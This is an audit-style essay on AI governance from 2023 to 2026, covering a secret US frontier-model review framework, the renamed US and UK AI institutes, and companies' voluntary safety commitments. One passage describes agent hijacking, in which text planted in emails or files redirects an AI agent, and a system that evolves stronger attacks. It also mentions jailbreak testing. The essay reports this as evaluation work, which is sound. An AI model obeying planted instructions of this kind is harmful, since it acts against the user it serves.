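On 2 June 2026 Trump signed his own AI security order, Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). He had planned to sign a broader version on 21 May. According to *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026), he postponed it because he disliked "certain aspects", reportedly after calls from technology leaders and his former AI adviser David Sacks.

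Much of the order is about protecting government computers, but one section concerns new models. Officials must develop classified tests of how good a model is at hacking, along with a threshold above which it becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence and protects military networks, decides which models qualify. Officials must also design a voluntary framework under which developers can ask whether their model qualifies and, if it does, give the government access to it.

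The access lasts for up to 30 days before the developer releases the model to other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, whom the government helps to choose. Under the text, this period comes before the partners' early access, so the public might wait longer than the 30 days that many news reports describe. The order also states that nothing in the section authorizes compulsory licensing or approval of new models.

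It is tempting to call this the old reporting duty under a new name, but the two differ on almost every point.

| | Reporting duty (October 2023) | Voluntary framework (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10^26 operations, a published figure | Good enough at hacking to pass a classified threshold |
| What the government gets | Reports on training, security and test results | Access to the model itself |
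| When | From the planning of a training run onward | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model |
| Main risks | Biological weapons, hacking, influence over events, self-replication | Hacking |
| Computing clusters | Owners must report them | Not covered |
| Can a developer refuse? | No | Yes, on paper |

The new arrangement is better in two respects. Officials who can use a model will learn things that the developer's report might leave out, and a threshold based on what a model can do is less likely to become outdated than a fixed number of operations.

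But it is much narrower, and would not cover a model that made it easy to create a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking. The government also hears about a model only when it is nearly finished, and has no systematic way of knowing who is training which models. The US safety institute's own agreements with developers fill part of this gap, but they are also voluntary.

### The framework nobody outside could read

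The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* says the framework was due by 1 August 2026. CBS News's *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported that a White House official confirmed on 3 August that it was final but gave no details. On 4 August, officials went through it with more than a dozen technology companies. They did not plan to publish it, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), and the order did not require them to.

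Some of the contents leaked immediately. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that the review does not apply to open models, which anyone can download and modify. The 2023 duty had no such exemption. The exemption leaves a large gap if open models become good at hacking, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it.

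Officials have a reasonable case for keeping the tests secret, since a developer that knew them could train its model to fall just short of the threshold. But the order classifies only the benchmarking process. The framework sets out the procedure: who applies to whom, what the government may do with a model, and how it chooses partners. Most of that would be of little use to a hacker.

Secrecy may also weaken the framework. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) cites people in the industry who said that companies left out of the briefing might not volunteer for a process they knew so little about. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points to another weakness. The NSA's director both sets the standard and judges models against it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. The paper proposes that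 independent, federally funded research centers assess the models and that NIST publish the criteria for trusted partners.

The demand for publication came from several directions:

- On 4 August, five Democratic senators questioned what Sen. Mark Warner's office (2026) called "opaque standards". In their letter, which MeriTalk quoted, they argued that evaluating frontier models properly "requires a statutory framework".
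- By early September the nonprofit Protect Democracy had sued for the documents, as Hale (2026) reported in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*.
- On 9 September, 28 groups wrote to Trump. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) has signatures from both the left-leaning Center for American Progress and the conservative Americans for Prosperity. They accepted that the government might withhold some passages, but argued that sharing the rules only with the largest companies would favor those companies.

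The lawsuit produced 132 pages of records within weeks, but Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, described the framework as only "very partly" revealed. The administration later refused to hand over the key documents despite an agreement it made in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. In October, Democrats in Congress were still asking for the framework, as Gold (2026) reported in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*.

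### How voluntary is it?

Developers can formally decline to take part, but events in the summer of 2026 make it less certain that they can in practice. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business news service Yicai, describes two government interventions. In mid-June the Commerce Department used its export-control powers against Anthropic, which had to take its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models offline. Later that month, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a few partners, each approved by officials. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Yicai that companies could not realistically refuse once the White House saw a security risk.

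Both interventions came before the framework was ready, so they don't show how it works, but they do show that the government has other ways to put pressure on a developer. A company that knows this may have its own reasons to volunteer. The law firm Skadden suggested in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) that the framework could become a foundation for more substantial oversight, and advised developers to consider allowing for the 30 days in their release plans. But such pressure is a poor substitute for a written duty, which would require every developer above a known threshold to provide the same information, whereas here officials choose when to act and on whom.

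The government can therefore examine some of the most capable models before release, which restores one function of Biden's order in a different form. The compulsory reports on training runs, model-weight security and computing clusters have not returned, nor has any duty to share test results on biological weapons or self-replication. Because the framework is secret, outsiders cannot tell how many developers have used it.

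| Provision of Biden's order | End of January 2025 | End of 2025 | Early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports on large training runs and red-team tests | Revoked | Revoked | Revoked; Order 14409 is a partial functional successor, use unknown |
| Reports on large computing clusters | Revoked | Revoked | Revoked, no successor |
| Commerce rule for quarterly reports | Left unimplemented | Left unimplemented | Left unimplemented |
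| Commerce rule on foreign cloud customers | Left unimplemented (proposal completed) | Left unimplemented | No final rule known |
| Guidance for agencies (M-24-10) | Kept, under review | Revoked; M-25-21 is a weaker functional successor | No change known |
| Chief AI officers | Kept | Kept | No change known |
| NIST's two companion guides | Completed | Completed | Completed |
| One-off reports on finance, infrastructure and weapons | Completed | Completed | Completed |
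| DNA-synthesis screening framework | Kept | Diluted, replacement overdue | Unknown |
| Research computing pilot | Kept | Kept | No change known |

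## Checking the government AI safety institutes

Trump kept the US AI Safety Institute, though he could have closed it almost as easily as he revoked Biden's order, since no law had created it. The American institute and its British counterpart both date from the same week as the order and are still working, but neither has "safety" in its name any more. Britain's became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026.

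### Two new names in Washington

The American institute is part of NIST, the standards agency in the Commerce Department. According to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership*, early in 2025 the institute narrowly escaped major cuts by DOGE, the team Trump had set up to shrink the government, and it had no part in that winter's AI summit in Paris. In May 2025 officials were planning to rename the institute but keep the word "safety". An early draft of the press release gave it largely the same responsibilities as before.

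The final version in June dropped the word "safety". Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, quoted in Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute*, complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". But the institute's standards had always been voluntary, so they had never legally limited anyone. Lutnick also said the renamed center would make sure commercial AI stayed secure.

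The second change came from a much broader order, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which Trump signed on 29 September 2026. It requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that this applies to letters, websites, reports and policy documents, but not to statutes.

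In the technology industry, "superintelligence" usually means a hypothetical intellect that surpasses the best human minds in almost every field. Trump's order instead uses US law's existing definition of artificial intelligence, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set, including software that recommends films. The order also gave Trump's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*). That period ended in late November, but on 6 December Giella was still quoting the existing definition.

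NIST acted quickly. It last edited *Super intelligence* (2017), the web page that introduces its AI work, the day after Trump signed. Results elsewhere are mixed. Giella found that half of the 12 projects in an Energy Department announcement about "Super Intelligence" still had "AI" in their names, and California's governor ordered state agencies to keep the old term.

### The written task, line by line

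When the Commerce Department announced the institute in November 2023, it wanted standards for the safety, security and testing of models, standards for authenticating AI-made content, and places where researchers could test for new risks. A strategy from May 2024 covered risks to national security, public safety and individual rights. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director, described a similar range of aims that spring, which Nextgov summarized as reducing the risks of models and watermarking AI-made content so that people could recognize it.

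The current task list is in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

| Task | Safety Institute, 2023–24 | CAISI, from June 2025 | CAISSI, from autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidelines and voluntary standards | Yes, for safety and security | Yes, mainly for security | Unchanged |
| Voluntary agreements with developers | Yes, from August 2024 | Yes | Unchanged |
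| Tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks | Yes, among other risks | Yes, as the main examples of "demonstrable risks" | Unchanged |
| Authenticating AI-made content | Yes | Dropped | Still absent |
| Risks to individual rights | Yes | Dropped | Still absent |
| Assessing rivals' models and the state of competition | No | Added | Unchanged |
| Looking for backdoors and foreign influence in rivals' models | No | Added | Unchanged |
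| Main contact in government for the AI industry | No | Added | Unchanged |
| Work abroad | Cooperation with allied governments | Opposing "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology | Unchanged |

In the autumn 2026 column, almost nothing in the text has changed except that "AI" became "SI". In a June 2025 presentation, NIST (2025) described the center's purpose as "harnessing and securing the potential of commercial AI systems". The current page has the same sentence with only that change.

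The change in June 2025 was more substantial. The center lost its duties on AI-generated content and individual rights, although some of that work continued elsewhere in NIST. A March 2026 briefing lists projects on detecting deepfakes at another of the agency's laboratories (NIST, 2026).

One addition, looking for backdoors in Chinese models, is ordinary security work that a safety institute could reasonably have done under its old name. Another, opposing foreign regulation, is diplomacy on behalf of American companies. It creates a conflict of interest, because the office that examines American models for dangers now also has to argue abroad for lighter regulation of the companies that make them.

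The March briefing also lists the center's five areas of focus: helping AI spread through the American economy, promoting the adoption of American AI abroad, tracking competition with China, supporting secure deployment, and protecting American AI from adversaries. The list does not mention checking whether American models could help someone make a weapon, though other pages of the briefing show that the center's staff spend much of their time on this.

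### What the developers agreed to

The institute signed its first testing agreements in August 2024, with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to NIST's March briefing, such agreements give the center privileged access to models before and after release. The center shares its results with the developer in confidence so that the developer can improve its safeguards. Developers also waive their terms of service, which would otherwise forbid testers from trying to jailbreak a model (trick it into doing what its developer has trained it to refuse).

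CAISI renegotiated both agreements to reflect the new administration's priorities, as MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* confirms. NIST has said only that the changes follow the commerce secretary's directions and the July 2025 AI action plan, so outsiders can't tell whether the government gave up any access.

On 5 May 2026 the center added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind* reports that the center had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on leading models that were still unreleased. Developers often supplied versions with weaker safeguards or none. Testers learn much more from these versions than from the public ones, because a refusal can hide an ability that a thief or a skilled jailbreaker could still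 use. The new agreements also allow testing in classified settings.

In November 2024 the institute set up the TRAINS Taskforce to coordinate tests related to national security. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists its first members, including the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health. According to a note NIST later added to the page, more than ten agencies were taking part by May 2026.

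The institute continued some of its old work under the new priorities, including its research on agent hijacking. In this kind of attack, someone plants text in the emails or files that an AI agent reads, which makes the agent do something other than what its user asked. The institute published experiments on hijacking in January 2025, before it was renamed. Its researchers had built an imitation of Google's office software and used language models to fill it with thousands of realistic files.

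Under CAISI, staff then built a system that evolves better attacks by varying them, keeping those that work best and repeating the process. The effort it needs measures how well a model resists. A fixed set of attacks is a weaker test because it often makes a model look safer than it is. NIST now also uses the system to compare American and Chinese models, and reports that the Chinese ones are much easier to hijack. The science has continued and improved, but it has also become part of an argument about whose AI the world should buy.

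All of these agreements are voluntary, and none gives the center power to stop a release. Five large developers had agreed to take part by May 2026, up from two in 2024. None of the announcements named Meta or Amazon, although both made commitments at the White House in 2023.

### What the center stopped publishing

In late 2024 the American and British institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release and published their findings.

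That kind of openness seems to have ended. In June 2026 the administration reportedly told the center to stop issuing public reports on what leading models can do (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). In August members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped. By November the center had stopped publishing its research altogether, according to an Associated Press story on ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

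The last description goes too far. NIST's news list includes an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June, and a later item on its successor. The list also includes a joint project with the British institute and a guide to handling incidents while training and testing models. A further draft guide, on measuring whether AI makes people better at a task, is open for comment until 22 February 2027.

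Since the June 2025 change, the models named in the assessments on NIST's list have been Chinese, from DeepSeek and Z.ai. The center has also been testing unreleased American models, but it shares those results with the developers and other agencies. So the public can read an official account of the weaknesses of Chinese models, but not of the American models that far more Americans use.

There are decent reasons for some of this secrecy. A detailed report on how well a model hacks could help hackers, and companies would be less willing to hand over unreleased models if they expected the findings to be published. But the two institutes did publish useful results on o1, so testers can get access without keeping everything secret. When the institutes publish nothing, nobody outside can check whether a developer fixed what the testers found.

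### Money, leaders and a law

Congress provided up to $10 million for the center in fiscal 2026, the same ceiling it had set for the original institute in 2024. The Associated Press puts this at about one-eighth of the British institute's budget. The American center now works with more developers and agencies and has taken on several new tasks without more money. OpenAI, one of the companies whose models it tests, has urged policymakers to increase the center's funding.

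The center has also had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the administration hired one and fired him within days. Chris Fall, who had worked at the Energy Department during Trump's first term, took over that month and resigned three months later. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* counts this as the second leadership change in that period. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) dates the news to 21 July, when NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head. Raman was still doing both jobs in November.

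That month, two former officials told the Associated Press that staff at the center had recently been asked to report informally to an office in the White House. Critics fear that political staff could alter or bury findings that embarrass the industry. Others think that closeness to the president could bring the center influence and money. Because both officials spoke anonymously and the White House did not answer specific questions about the center, their account is weaker evidence than the budget or the vacancy. It is still plausible, because the administration has been centralizing its work on AI security. Under Executive Order 14409, for instance, the NSA's director decides which models have dangerous hacking abilities, while CAISSI's written task is to lead *unclassified* evaluations.

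Congress could make the center more secure by establishing it in law. On 25 June 2026 the House science committee voted unanimously for a bill that would do this (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). The bill would also rename the center again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. That name would probably remain, because Trump's order on terminology exempts statutes.

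The bill would authorize $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, but Congress would still have to provide the money separately. Its sponsor, the California Republican Jay Obernolte, called the amount "insufficient". He offered an amendment for $100 million but withdrew it, conceding that nobody yet knew what the center needed. He also withdrew a proposal to lift a cap on how many technical experts the center could hire.

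The unanimous vote suggests that the center has support in both parties. But Obernolte is also working on a broader draft that combines the same provision with a much more contentious one that would override many state AI laws. Neither is known to have had a final vote.

### The consortium and the international network

In February 2024 the institute founded the AI Safety Institute Consortium, a group of companies, universities and nonprofits, to help develop its guidelines. The consortium began with just over 200 members and is now called the NIST AI Consortium. In March 2026 NIST counted more than 290 member organizations and said it was planning a "re-envisioned" version. The consortium therefore passes the checks for existence and membership, but a long membership list is poor evidence of work, because joining is easy and makes a company look good. It is still unclear what the new version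 will do.

The US Commerce and State departments hosted the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members wanted to test models in ways that would let them compare results across countries. In late 2025 the network changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science. It has since published a list of good practices and open questions about measuring AI.

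The network's new name is clumsy but describes its technical work fairly well. It also leaves out the words "safety" and "institutes", which makes membership easier for governments that dislike the word "safety" or have renamed their institutes. The United States has remained a member, even though it now has a center whose written task includes resisting other countries' rules.

### Britain's institute

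In April 2023, before its summit, the British government promised £100 million for a taskforce on the models behind chatbots. It soon named this the Frontier AI Taskforce and appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, to lead it. In November 2023 the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, set up to test advanced models, do basic research on safety, and share information with other governments, companies and the public. Like its American counterpart, it belongs to a ministry and has no power to block a model's release.

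The UK technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. He said it would concentrate on serious risks such as weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. He also set up a team with the Home Office to study criminal misuse. The change narrowed the institute's work, which had included some social harms, but its main work was still testing advanced models for dangerous abilities, as it had always been.

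The British institute is much better funded than the American one. It says its budget is £66 million a year, which is roughly consistent with the Associated Press's ratio between the two budgets, and it employs more than 100 technical staff. It gives away Inspect, the testing software it wrote, so that others can repeat its methods.

The British institute also publishes more about the most important models. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, draws on two years of tests. By then, leading models could complete about half of the institute's apprentice-level hacking tasks, up from about a tenth at the start of 2024. The testers also found ways around the safeguards of every system they examined, although this had become much harder on some models. Such results are useful to officials elsewhere because they cover American models. In the summer of 2026, the institute was still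 working with the American center.

Kyle dropped "safety" from the British institute's name almost four months before Lutnick dropped it from the American one, so the change was not only the work of Trump's officials. British ministers may have been trying to please Washington, but they also had their own reasons to prefer "security", which suggests weapons and criminals rather than arguments about what a chatbot may say.

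### A new label or a new purpose?

Some people saw the American change of June 2025 as little more than a rebranding, though Lutnick presented it as a break with the past. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie quotes Brad Carson, head of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, who welcomed the "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name".

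Both men had reasons to describe the center as they did. Carson's group wants the government to test advanced AI, and it was more likely to get funding for an institute seen as surviving with support in both parties than for one seen as abolished. Lutnick was working for a president who had just revoked Biden's order, and keeping one of Biden's institutions was easier to defend if he called it something new. The center's actions since then are better evidence than either man's statement.

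Neither a mere change of name nor a turn to serving the industry explains the center's record very well. The center tested more models and signed up more developers, and its staff asked for versions without safeguards. If it had become a servant of the industry, it should have lost interest in the dangers of American models, since finding them is awkward for the companies it is supposed to help. But it also narrowed the risks it looks at, took on commercial and diplomatic tasks, and stopped telling the public about leading models. If only its name had changed, it should have kept publishing what it found.

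Mahoney and Thelen's prediction of conversion is partly right. The center's new managers gave it new tasks but mostly kept the old ones. Testing for cyber, biological and chemical risks probably lasted because Biden's and Trump's officials both saw it as a national security matter.

The dates of the renamings are also a poor guide to when the work changed. The written task changed a lot with the first renaming, in June 2025, but testing continued. The second renaming, in autumn 2026, left the task unchanged. The most damaging developments were the reported halt to publication and the loss of a permanent director, and both came between the renamings, while the written task stayed the same.

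| Check | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Exists without a statute; a bill has passed committee | Exists without its own statute, inside a ministry |
| Written task | Fewer kinds of risk; commercial and diplomatic tasks added | Bias and free speech excluded, crime added, main task unchanged |
| Money and staff | $10 million a year; no permanent director | About eight times as much; more than 100 technical staff |
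| Actual use | More than 40 evaluations by May 2026, few of them public | Tests leading models and publishes results |
| Compliance | Five developers had agreed to give access by May 2026; outsiders can't check how fully they do | Developers give access voluntarily; outsiders can't check how fully |

The American institute counts as diluted from June 2025, because the audit's rules normally treat even partial conversion as dilution. That judgment was close at the end of 2025 and is clearer now. The British institute counts as renamed and kept.

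| Body or function | End of January 2025 | End of 2025 | Early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US institute | Kept | Renamed and diluted | Renamed again and diluted |
| Its testing of models before release | Kept | Kept | Kept, with more developers |
| Its public reports on leading American models | Kept | Diluted | Diluted, reportedly halted |
| UK institute | Kept | Renamed and kept | Renamed and kept |
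| NIST's consortium | Kept | Renamed and kept | Renamed and kept, redesign planned |
| International network | Kept | Renamed and kept | Renamed and kept |

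## Checking the promises companies made

Trump's power to revoke Biden's executive order did not extend to the promises companies made to Biden's White House in 2023. Those promises remained on paper after the change of president, so an audit has to look at what the companies did.

### Eight commitments and two scope clauses

Seven companies signed in July 2023, among them Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Eight more, including Nvidia and Salesforce, followed in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The July text, published in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), contains eight commitments:

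1. red-team major new models, partly with independent experts
2. share information about risks with other companies and governments
3. protect unreleased model weights from hackers and disloyal staff
4. reward outsiders who find and report weaknesses
5. mark AI-made audio and images so that people can recognize them
6. publish reports on the abilities, limits and safety tests of major new models
7. do research on social risks such as bias and loss of privacy
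8. build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer

The red-teaming promise was the most detailed. Testers had to consider biological, chemical and radiological weapons, hacking, AI models' use of tools and physical systems, self-replication, and social harms such as discrimination. But the text didn't specify how much testing was enough or set any deadlines.

It also had a scope clause, under which any commitment that mentioned particular models applied only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". It gave GPT-4, Claude 2 and three others as examples of that frontier. The promises about testing, weights, rewards, marking and reports therefore covered no model that anyone could use in July 2023. Ee and O’Brien's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* called this explicit focus on frontier models notable.

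The word "current" can be read in two ways. If it means July 2023, the promises cover any model stronger than GPT-4, which by 2026 includes most new models from large developers. If it means the time of each new model's release, they cover only a model that beats every other model already released, so they never apply to a company whose models always come second.

The September text, in the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), avoids this problem by covering models more powerful than the company's own best model. Otherwise a company like Salesforce, which was not about to overtake GPT-4, would have promised very little about its models. But the September signatories made a weaker promise about testing, because they had to consider the listed dangers only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case".

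### What the companies could show by the end of 2024

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough check. It splits the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the White House text. The commitment to protect model weights, for example, became three indicators: storing the weights in a secure environment, having a program to detect insider threats, and limiting access to staff who need it. Scoring 16 companies on all 30 indicators took 480 judgments.

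The researchers counted only what each company had published by 31 December 2024, and ignored press reports, leaks and outside analysis. They collected the main documents by hand and used an AI search service to find more. Two of them then scored every item separately, giving a source and a quotation for each score. They agreed on 363 of the 480 items (76%), and the whole team settled the rest. That is a lot of disagreement for yes-or-no questions, and the researchers blame much of it on the vague wording of the commitments.

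OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with 13%, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The average was 52%.

| Commitment | Average score | What is behind the number |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-made audio and images | 92% | Half the companies made no such models and could not fail |
| Public reports on models | 64% | All 16 reported abilities, but only five reported safety evaluations |
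| Research on social risks | 55% | Only Google and Inflection showed that their trust and safety teams had real power |
| Sharing information | 53% | All 16 had joined a forum, but only two shared non-public information with the government |
| Red-teaming | 35% | Only Anthropic and OpenAI covered every risk on the list |
| Helping with society's problems | 35% | No company got the point for helping citizens understand AI |
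| Rewards for reporting weaknesses | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Protecting model weights | 17% | Eleven companies scored zero |

These averages are less precise than they look. Wang and colleagues give the overall figure as 52% in the published abstract but 53% in another version of the paper. Most of the difference comes from Palantir, whose score for protecting model weights is zero in the text but full marks in a table. With full marks for Palantir, the average for protecting weights is 23% rather than 17%, which is still low.

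The July signatories averaged 69% and the September ones 45%. The researchers suspect that the commitments better fit how the first group already did business. Inflection's score supports this, because it signed in July but got only 37%, less than the September average. The other six July signatories averaged 74%. They are the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. The scores seem to depend on whether a company works on frontier models, not on when it signed.

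### What the scores leave out

A zero in this study means that the researchers found too little public evidence, not necessarily that the company broke its promise. Only the commitment on public reports required companies to publish anything. The problem is worst for the commitment to secure model weights, because publishing details of the defenses would help thieves. Companies also have strong commercial reasons to guard their most valuable property, so the 17% score probably greatly understates how well they keep this commitment.

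Other scores are probably too generous. The researchers gave a point for any step that met a minimum standard, even if the company acted contrary to it elsewhere. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organizations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child exploitation. The researchers also counted only companies' own statements, which nobody outside the companies had confirmed. They did reject some of the companies' claims. Salesforce, for example, claimed credit for its bug bounty program but hadn't specified that the program covered its AI systems.

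The study also can't show that the promises changed anything, because it has no scores from before July 2023. OpenAI had more than 50 outside experts test GPT-4 before its release that March, according to its technical report, so it had already done what it promised the White House four months later. The journalist Melissa Heikkilä published an earlier review in *MIT Technology Review* on the first anniversary of the commitments, relying on the companies' answers to her questions. According to Wang and colleagues, she found progress on red-teaming and watermarking but less on sharing information and public reporting, which broadly matches the scores.

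At least one score would be higher now. Anthropic and OpenAI got the point for sharing information with the government because of their testing agreements with the US safety institute. Google DeepMind and Microsoft have since signed similar agreements, so four of the 16 companies would now get the point, up from two.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Some companies also wrote their own safety policies in 2023. These are not among the ten measures in this audit, all of which involved a government. But they were much more specific than the White House commitments, so it is easier to see when a company changed its mind.

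Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published on 19 September 2023, defined capability levels and the safeguards a model at each level would need. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organization GovAI, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that keep the risk acceptable.

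Anthropic left its main promise in place for more than two years but changed many of the details. The changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists each revision, usually with a reason.

| Revision | What changed | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Six months between full rounds of tests instead of three; a reasoned case for safety instead of tests fixed in advance | Staff were rushing the tests, and fixed methods went out of date |
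| March 2025 | No more promise to define the tests for the next level before reaching the current one | Dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat levels |
| May 2025 | Security rules for the third level no longer have to stop sophisticated insiders | The main danger was users getting around safeguards, not staff stealing the model |
| February 2026 | No more promise to pause regardless of what rivals do | A lone pause could leave the least careful developers setting the pace |
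| July 2026 | Unredacted risk reports go to at least 200 employees instead of all regular staff | Some details are too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company |

Each reason is plausible, but most of these changes made the policy easier to comply with. In October 2024 Anthropic also admitted that it had broken some of its own rules. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and it responded by doubling the time allowed. It had also left basic techniques for getting a model to perform at its best out of some tests. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and it deserves credit for disclosing them.

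In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its third-level security standard eight days before first applying it to a model, Claude Opus 4.

The February 2026 revision was the most important. Anthropic (2026) presented it as a way to reinforce what had worked, fix shortcomings and be more open about its decisions. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says of the industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that the danger to society depends on the combined actions of all developers. It says that if one stopped to improve its safeguards while others went ahead, the world could end up less safe, because the careful company could no longer do leading safety research.

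This is a serious argument, but Anthropic also had competitors in 2023, and it concedes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". However, the old policy was getting closer to imposing real requirements. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic reported that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed one of the policy's thresholds for automating AI research.

The rewritten policy still requires Anthropic to delay a model under some conditions. One applies if Anthropic has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. Another applies if every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that it has contained the risk. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has plausibly doubled the pace of AI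 progress. In the policy's example, computing power and the efficiency of methods each triple in a normal year, for a combined 9-fold gain. At double the pace, the gain in a year would be 81-fold (9 × 9).

In July 2026 Anthropic clarified this definition. If AI greatly speeds up research but other factors slow it down by as much, the doubling doesn't count as having happened. Anthropic reasons that progress might then continue at the same rate instead of accelerating. The clarification still makes some of the remaining promises to delay apply less often. Anthropic also warns in the policy that it will often know too little about competitors to tell whether those promises apply.

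The rewrite also added duties. Anthropic must publish regular risk reports on its models and seek outside reviews of them, and since April 2026 a trust that helps oversee the company has had to approve the reviewers. Anthropic also sets itself safety goals, which it calls "not hard commitments but rather public goals", and says it has met some of them. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that an automated system for finding ways around its biological-weapons safeguards was ready in October 2026, almost three months early. Version 3.4 of the policy, from July, was still current when Anthropic updated its page on 2 December.

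On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced a six-week delay to its next frontier model so that it could develop new protections, Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. Chief executive Dario Amodei said he might extend the delay if he wasn't satisfied with progress by January. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the AI safety community had increasingly criticized Anthropic, and that the company's shares rose on news of the delay.

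In February, therefore, the company had dropped its promise to pause, and in November it paused anyway. But the pause that Eadicicco (2026) describes in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* applies to the general release of new models, while the 2023 promise also covered training them. Anthropic also decided itself when to pause and for how long. The pause is good evidence that a company may hold back a model without having promised to, but nobody outside the company could have relied on it. Amodei doesn't seem to think voluntary action is enough either. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes principles for legislation and lists what Anthropic has done voluntarily in the meantime.

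### OpenAI's framework and its pledge of computing power

OpenAI made the most measurable promise of the period. On 5 July 2023, in *Introducing Superalignment*, it announced a team that would work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to this problem over the next four years.

OpenAI pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured by July 2023 to safety research. People often remember the pledge as a fifth of all the company's computing power, but the amount pledged became a smaller share of the total as OpenAI bought more. It was still a great deal of computing power for safety research.

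The team lasted less than a year. Its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI moved the remaining staff to other groups. The company said it wanted to integrate the work more deeply into the rest of its research, but Leike wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". That month Fortune, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, reported that the group had never received the promised share and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for more.

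Former staff may have had grievances, but several people gave the same account, and Leike complained publicly under his own name. OpenAI could have settled the matter by publishing how much computing power the team used. The four years run until July 2027, so the company could in theory still provide the computing power it promised, but the team it made the promise about no longer exists. The pledge counts as unimplemented. The White House scores can be a poor guide to a company's priorities, since OpenAI got the point for advancing AI safety research in the same year that it closed this team.

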